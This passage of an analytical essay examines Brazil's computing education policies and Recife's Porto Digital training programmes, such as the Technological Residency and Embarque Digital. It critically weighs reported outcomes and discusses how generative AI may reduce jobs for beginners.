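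Meira wanted the human sciences to be part of such a strategy. He said they shouldn't have to depend on what is left over from the science budget, and cited the British physicist C. P. Snow, who argued that people were losing the ability to understand the context in which they used science. Brazil once relied on individual thinkers, such as the economist Celso Furtado and the sociologist Gilberto Freyre, to understand itself. Meira argued that it now needs interdisciplinary teams whose members are each expert in one field.

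Motta and Ribeiro disagree, at least implicitly. They want the curriculum to stop separating technical and human competence, so that every computing student learns both. Meira was discussing research, but his model would let a programmer remain a specialist and rely on a sociologist for the rest. Each student would have less to learn, which matters in a course that is already full, but the model only works if the programmer knows enough to recognise when the sociologist has found a serious problem.

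### What governments have done since

Governments have been fairly active in education since Meira complained. In 2022 the National Education Council added a computing supplement, BNCC Computação, to the national curriculum. It covers computational thinking, how digital systems work, and digital culture. Ribeiro and Duran write that the supplement makes computing compulsory in basic education, which in Brazil runs from early childhood to the end of secondary school.

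Paula Valim de Lima, a critic of the other measures, gives the fullest account of them in *Privatização digital da educação brasileira* (2026). The National Digital Education Policy of 2023 has four parts: digital inclusion, digital education in schools, training for people of working age, and research. Its section on schools closely resembles BNCC Computação. The Connected Schools strategy, also from 2023, aims to bring good internet access to every public school in basic education and to get teachers to use it. A 2021 law had already given the states R$3.5 billion for educational internet access, and the auction of 5G licences provided another R$3.1 billion for internet in schools.

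Progress is easiest to see in internet access. Lima cites official data from March 2026 showing that more than 97% of schools are online, and that more than 70% of those have an adequate connection. That is about 68% of all schools, so nearly a third may still lack an adequate connection. Lima notes that the debate is now moving from connecting schools to using the technology in them.

By Meira's distinction, a connected school has only digitised. It could teach computing as one more lecture, with pupils copying definitions of "algorithm" from the board, and still comply with much of the new curriculum on paper. Whether it does better depends largely on its teachers. *Grandes Desafios da Educação em Computação 2025–2035*, from the Sociedade Brasileira de Computação (SBC), lists teacher training and accessible teaching materials for basic education as the first of five challenges. SBC helped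 to write the computing supplement, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles. Meira's complaint about teachers therefore still seems to apply, unlike his complaint about strategy.

Teachers also have more guidance on AI now than when Meira told them that nobody knew how to use it. The education ministry, MEC, has issued a document that tells school systems which uses of AI it considers meaningful and which don't help pupils learn. The state of Bahia published guidelines for its own schools in February 2026. It disclosed that it used Gemini 3, NotebookLM and Perplexity to summarise references and help with the drafting, and that people reviewed the result (Governo da Bahia, 2026). This combination of disclosure and human review is a decent model for pupils' essays.

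The federal AI plan is closer to the kind of strategy Meira asked for because it assigns money to its aims, though little of the money is for training.

### Who decides what schools teach

Lima thinks the role of private organisations in these policies is a deeper fault than slow delivery. She finds that many of the same ones helped to draft each policy. The most influential is CIEB, an association that promotes technology in schools and brings together the foundations of companies and wealthy families. Another is MegaEdu, which the billionaire Jorge Paulo Lemann created in 2022 to promote fast internet in schools. Less than a year later it had a seat on the council that allocates a public telecommunications fund. Lima reports that MegaEdu discloses neither its members nor its finances.

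Lima argues that business gains from this in two ways. It can shape what pupils learn, favouring flexibility, enterprise and the emotional resilience to put up with insecure work. It also gains access to public money, because schools that must have platforms need suppliers. CIEB once ran a catalogue that offered education officials products from more than 480 companies. Lima adds that talk of "the future" makes the choices of particular people look inevitable.

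Her evidence about influence is good, and the case of MegaEdu would trouble many people who don't share her Marxist view of the state. But the contributors to BNCC Computação also included SBC, a forum of computing teacher-training courses and the associations of state and municipal education secretaries, so business didn't write it alone. Her analysis of documents can't show whether pupils in connected schools learn more or less than before. And a skill that employers want may still be good for pupils, since someone who understands how an algorithm allocates deliveries is better placed to challenge it.

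Lima doesn't mention Meira, CESAR or Porto Digital in her article, but parts of it apply to his views. Meira's call for people to keep reinventing their skills is close to the language of adaptability that she distrusts. His idea of using AI to analyse thousands of students would probably mean giving a company's platform a central place in public schools, and he doesn't tell Bett Blog who would own the data or be responsible for the AI's mistakes.

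Meira and Lima are closer on the role of the state than one might expect. Meira told Pesquisa FAPESP that "no company has defined the trajectory of a nation" and that long-term planning is the government's job. They disagree about partnership between the state and business, which Meira sees as the way to carry out a national strategy. Lima thinks it makes public education lose control of its purpose. A government could draw on both views by teaching computing in every school while publishing who drafts the curriculum, keeping pupils' data under public control and letting teachers refuse a platform that doesn't help.

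## Training people in computing: the Recife example

Since the 1990s, Recife has had the kind of partnership between government, universities and business that Meira wants for all of Brazil. He helped create it, so it is the best available test of his ideas about training. However, most of the figures come from the organisations that run the programmes.

### Teachers first, then employers

When Meira returned from England in 1985, few Brazilian universities had an independent computing department. He and two colleagues at UFPE, Clylton Fernandes and Paulo Cunha, wrote a 15-year plan to make Recife known for computer science. The university had four doctors of computer science and wanted 20, so it sent dozens of students abroad for doctorates, after which they were to return to Recife. By 2021, Meira told Pesquisa FAPESP, UFPE's computing centre had close to 100 professors with doctorates.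 About 2,100 master's students and 500 doctoral students had graduated.

Training teachers first made sense because each new professor could teach hundreds of students. But this did nothing to keep the students in Recife. Garcia and colleagues write that companies in the Southeast, especially São Paulo, hired many of them. If 60% kept leaving, a department that doubled its graduates would also double the number who left.

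Meira, Fábio Silva and Ismar Kaufman founded CESAR in 1996 to create the missing jobs. It would pay local people to solve companies' problems and would also spin off new companies. When Porto Digital opened in 2000, CESAR moved all its staff into the run-down historic centre to get the park started.

Public policy helped a great deal, as Fernandes and Lacerda (2019) explain in *Em que cesta colocar os ovos*. A 1991 federal law gave hardware manufacturers tax relief if they spent at least 5% of their revenue on research and development. At least 2.3% of revenue had to go to projects with universities or independent institutes, including at least 0.8% of revenue to those in the North, Northeast and Centre-West. In 2014 UFPE's computing centre received R$76 million from companies under this law, more than any other public institution, and CESAR received R$70 million.

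The state government also provided buildings and about R$33 million to start the park. *Porto Digital Built a Tech Hub on a Tax Break* (Williams, 2026) reports that companies there benefit from a 2% city tax rate, which Brazil's tax reform is phasing out. A city that copied Recife's courses without this support would probably keep fewer of its graduates.

### Learning from companies' problems

In 2006 Porto Digital became home to what Meira describes as Brazil's first professional master's in computer science, followed by what he says was the country's first professional doctorate in software engineering. These degrees prepare people for solving problems at work rather than for academic careers. CESAR School now offers both, along with undergraduate courses in computing and design. In the eight years before 2021, Recife also put computing and robotics labs in all its municipal schools. Meira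 attributes the labs to Porto Digital's demand for qualified people, but he gives no figures on what pupils learned in them.

The park's main teaching method is the Technological Residency, which began in response to a shortage of graduates. According to *Porto Digital leva desafios de empresas para formação de estudantes* (Scofi, 2026), companies in the park had about 3,000 vacancies a year in 2019, while local institutions trained about 500 people. The residency is a compulsory subject in which groups of eight to ten students work on a real problem from a company. Some companies also teach. Serpro, a state-owned technology company, took over one subject in a systems analysis course at the college Senac.

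Suppose a clinic asks a group of students why so many patients miss their appointments. The students have to find out which records are unreliable, decide whether the clinic needs a program at all, and defend their answer to the person it will affect. A textbook exercise would instead give them clean data and a program to write. The clinic project is close to what Meira wants from education, and it gives students practice in the work that remains when code is easy to produce.

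The quality of the residency depends on how much attention the companies give it. In the second half of 2026, it had about 4,000 students and 100 companies, which makes 400 to 500 groups, or four or five per company. A busy company could easily set all its groups the same tidy exercise every term, and in a group of ten, three students can do the work for everyone.

### Embarque Digital

Embarque Digital, which the city government launched in 2021, is meant to open these jobs to poorer residents. It pays for public-school leavers to take computing degrees of about two and a half years and reserves half the places for black and brown students. The residency is part of the course. *Embarque Saúde* (Fischer, 2024), a proposal for a similar programme in health management, explains the reasoning. Many public-school leavers have good marks but still can't get onto the most competitive courses, so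 they settle for degrees with worse prospects while companies struggle to fill vacancies.

Porto Digital, which runs the programme, reported its early results in IASP's *Embarque Digital*, a 2023 entry for an award from the international association of science parks. The city had spent US$6 million on 1,069 students, or about US$5,600 each. More than 42% had jobs by the third period of the course, and only about 7% had dropped out, compared with 69% in computing courses in 2019. By October 2024 the city had offered more than 2,000 scholarships, according to Fischer. About half of a class had jobs in the sector before finishing, at salaries that doubled their families' previous income. Two-thirds of the students were black or brown, and a third were women.

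The comparison of dropout rates is probably unfair. The 69% looks like a total for whole courses, whereas most Embarque students still had time to drop out in 2023. If the 7% were a rate per semester, about 30% would leave over five semesters (1 − 0.93⁵). That would still be less than half of 69%, but free tuition and selection by exam may explain some of the difference.

Neither account is an independent evaluation, and neither estimates what the students would have done without the scholarship. The entrance exam offers a way to find out. Applicants just above the cut-off score are very similar to those just below it, except that they get a place. The effect of the programme on employment, for students near the cut-off, is therefore roughly

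effect = share in technology jobs just above the cut-off − share just below it.

If the shares were 50% and 35% (invented numbers), the programme would have raised employment in the sector by 15 percentage points, not 50. Researchers would need to make this comparison separately for the reserved places, which may have a different cut-off.

NAVE, one of CESAR's training programmes, combines secondary school with technical training in Pernambuco and Rio de Janeiro. CESAR's *Relatório de Impacto Projetos Educacionais* (2026) reports that 93% of NAVE's former pupils went on to higher education, whereas fewer than 25% of young Brazilians were at university in 2022. But families who choose a demanding technical school may already be more likely to send their children to university.

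FAST, a free course for people who want to enter or advance in technology, has issued more than 28,000 certificates. CESAR counts 3,821 people certified since 2023, so each must have received about seven on average. Of those who finished in 2024, 42% said they had found jobs in the field. This figure is hard to interpret because FAST also accepts people who want to advance in careers they already have.

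### Should universities train people for the market?

Meira told Pesquisa FAPESP that other professors had said it was a mistake to train people for the market, and that state universities took time to see the need for it. He replied that UFPE's computing centre had 270 places for students, who could hardly all become professors or researchers.

The arithmetic supports his point. If a department has 100 professors who each stay for 30 years, it needs to replace three or four a year. Even if several other universities hired its graduates, most of an intake of 270 students would have to do something other than become professors.

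But a professor might agree that most students will work in companies and still think that companies shouldn't shape the course. Employers know what they need this year, while a graduate may work for 40 years. A company also has little reason to pay for knowledge that mainly helps an employee move to a competitor, such as the theory behind many different tools. And a public university has other duties, including doing research that no company wants and making criticisms that some companies would dislike.

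Meira's reply doesn't address this version of the objection. The residency partly answers it, because it takes up one subject and leaves the rest of the course for fundamentals. In Embarque Digital, Porto Digital goes further and adapts the colleges' curricula to what companies want. Recife has both short vocational degrees and a main university computer science course, and adapting the curriculum this way seems easier to defend for the vocational degrees.

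### What Recife's growth proves

In 2021 Meira credited Porto Digital with about 11,500 jobs at an average salary four times that of Greater Recife. He also said that Recife had more computing students per 100,000 inhabitants than any other Brazilian city. At the end of 2025 the park had 541 companies and 24,079 workers, according to Williams, up from 475 companies and 21,551 workers a year earlier. Its companies' sales rose from R$2.5 billion in 2019 to R$6.2 billion in 2024, not adjusted for inflation.

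Júlio (2026), in *Pernambuco liderou empregos em Tecnologia da Informação no Nordeste em 2025*, reports about 22,000 formal technology jobs in the whole state, fewer than the 24,079 the park counts by itself. Both numbers can be right if the park's count includes accountants, contractors or people who work for its companies from elsewhere, but then 24,079 isn't the number of computing jobs in Recife.

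The pay figure is even weaker evidence of what the park achieved, because programmers earn more than the average worker almost everywhere. Suppose the average worker in Recife earns 100, and a computing graduate would earn 300 there without the park and 400 with it. The park's companies pay four times the average, but the park has raised the graduate's pay by only a third. If the graduate would otherwise have moved to São Paulo and earned 400, the park hasn't raised their pay at all, though it has kept the salary in Recife, which was the original aim.

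Meira doesn't compare Recife's growth with that of similar cities. Fernandes and Lacerda, both at UFPE, used official employment records to compare its technology sector with those of other state capitals from 2007 to 2017. They found that the sector had performed modestly while property values around the park had risen strongly, and they suggest that the project may have rewarded property owners more than innovation. Their findings seriously challenge the usual account of the park, although their data end before most of the recent growth. Recife might also have trailed other capitals by more without the park.

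A more favourable article, *Informática, instituciones y desarrollo local* (2022), concludes that government, universities and business together made technology part of Pernambuco's new economy and brought wider benefits to the region. The two views are compatible, because a sector can be good for a city and still grow more slowly than its rivals. Neither shows how much of the growth came from training rather than tax breaks, public research money or rising demand for software everywhere.

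The original problem also remains. In November 2026, 30 years after CESAR's founding, *Pernambuco forma talentos em tecnologia, mas enfrenta desafio de manter profissionais* (Júlio, 2026) reported that the state still struggles to keep the people it trains working in local companies. Remote work may have made this harder, since a programmer can now leave a Recife company for one in São Paulo without moving. The technology sector also remains concentrated in the state capital.

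Meira concedes that Recife still has "huge inequality". It was the sixth most unequal state capital in Brazil in 2022, and unemployment was 11% in early 2024, according to Fischer. It would be unreasonable to expect 24,000 jobs to transform a city of about 1.5 million people. Well-paid jobs can even increase inequality if the children of well-off families take most of them. That risk is the best argument for Embarque Digital, which changes who gets the jobs as well as how many there are.

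### If AI does the beginners' work

Recife built its training programmes to address a shortage of programmers. That shortage could disappear if companies need fewer beginners, and Duque's findings suggest that generative AI may already be hurting young Brazilian workers. If the residency's 4,000 students were spread evenly over courses of two and a half years and all of them finished, about 1,600 would graduate each year. Companies could in principle hire them all if there were still 3,000 vacancies, as in 2019. But if only half of those vacancies suited beginners and AI then halved that number, there would be 750 jobs for 1,600 graduates.

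The park's growth in 2025 shows that AI hasn't stopped its companies from hiring overall, but the total could have risen even if they hired fewer beginners. Embarque Digital's employment figures date from 2023 and 2024, before today's coding agents, so they can't show whether those tools have reduced hiring of beginners.

The residency could become more valuable in these conditions. If companies no longer pay juniors to learn on simple tasks, students need to get that experience elsewhere, and a supervised project for a real client is a good substitute. But companies have taken part while they needed recruits, and a company that plans to hire nobody has much less reason to spend its senior programmers' time on five groups of students. The city might then have to pay companies for supervision as well as colleges for tuition.

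Students would also have to practise different skills. Florescendo Talentos, a CESAR programme that has reached more than 34,000 students in Pernambuco's state schools, gives secondary pupils 560 hours of web development in Python, JavaScript, HTML and CSS. The programme takes computing well beyond the capital, and pupils still need to understand code to check it. But simple web pages are among the easiest things for AI to produce, so a certificate for making them is unlikely to impress employers for long.

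CESAR School has started to respond. On 30 September and 1 October 2026, it took part in an AI event at NERD, an R$18.5 million centre for training entrepreneurs (Vitória, 2026, *Porto Digital lança plataforma de R$ 18,5 milhões para ampliar ecossistema*). In one workshop, participants used generative AI to build working interfaces, and in another they connected AI agents to physical devices. *CESAR e CESAR School levam imersão prática em inteligência artificial* (Moraes, 2026) also lists sessions on turning the school into an "AI-native" university, with AI as a thinking partner in the classroom.

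The programme in Moraes (2026), *REC'n'Play Capítulo IA reúne especialistas e oficinas práticas no Bairro do Recife*, lists a third workshop, advertised as taking people from an idea to a working product in three hours. If that is realistic, a residency group that spends a whole term building a prototype is practising the wrong skill. It could build the prototype in the first week and spend the rest of the term finding out where it fails and whether anyone wants it.

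Porto Digital's president, Pierre Lucena, wants to base the park's next phase on entrepreneurship, AI, expansion inland and closer ties with universities, as Losada and Gazzi (2026) report in *Porto Digital mira negócios mais complexos para impulsionar nova fase de crescimento*. New companies could create some of the jobs that existing ones no longer offer. But a 20-year-old from a poor family can rarely afford to go without a salary while a company finds its first customers, so entrepreneurship is a weak substitute for the jobs that Embarque Digital was meant to provide.

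Meira led a workshop on AI strategy with André Neves and Rui Belfort, TDS's chief executive. It was for decision-makers rather than students. That may be the right audience, because beginners who gain experience through a residency still need companies to hire them.
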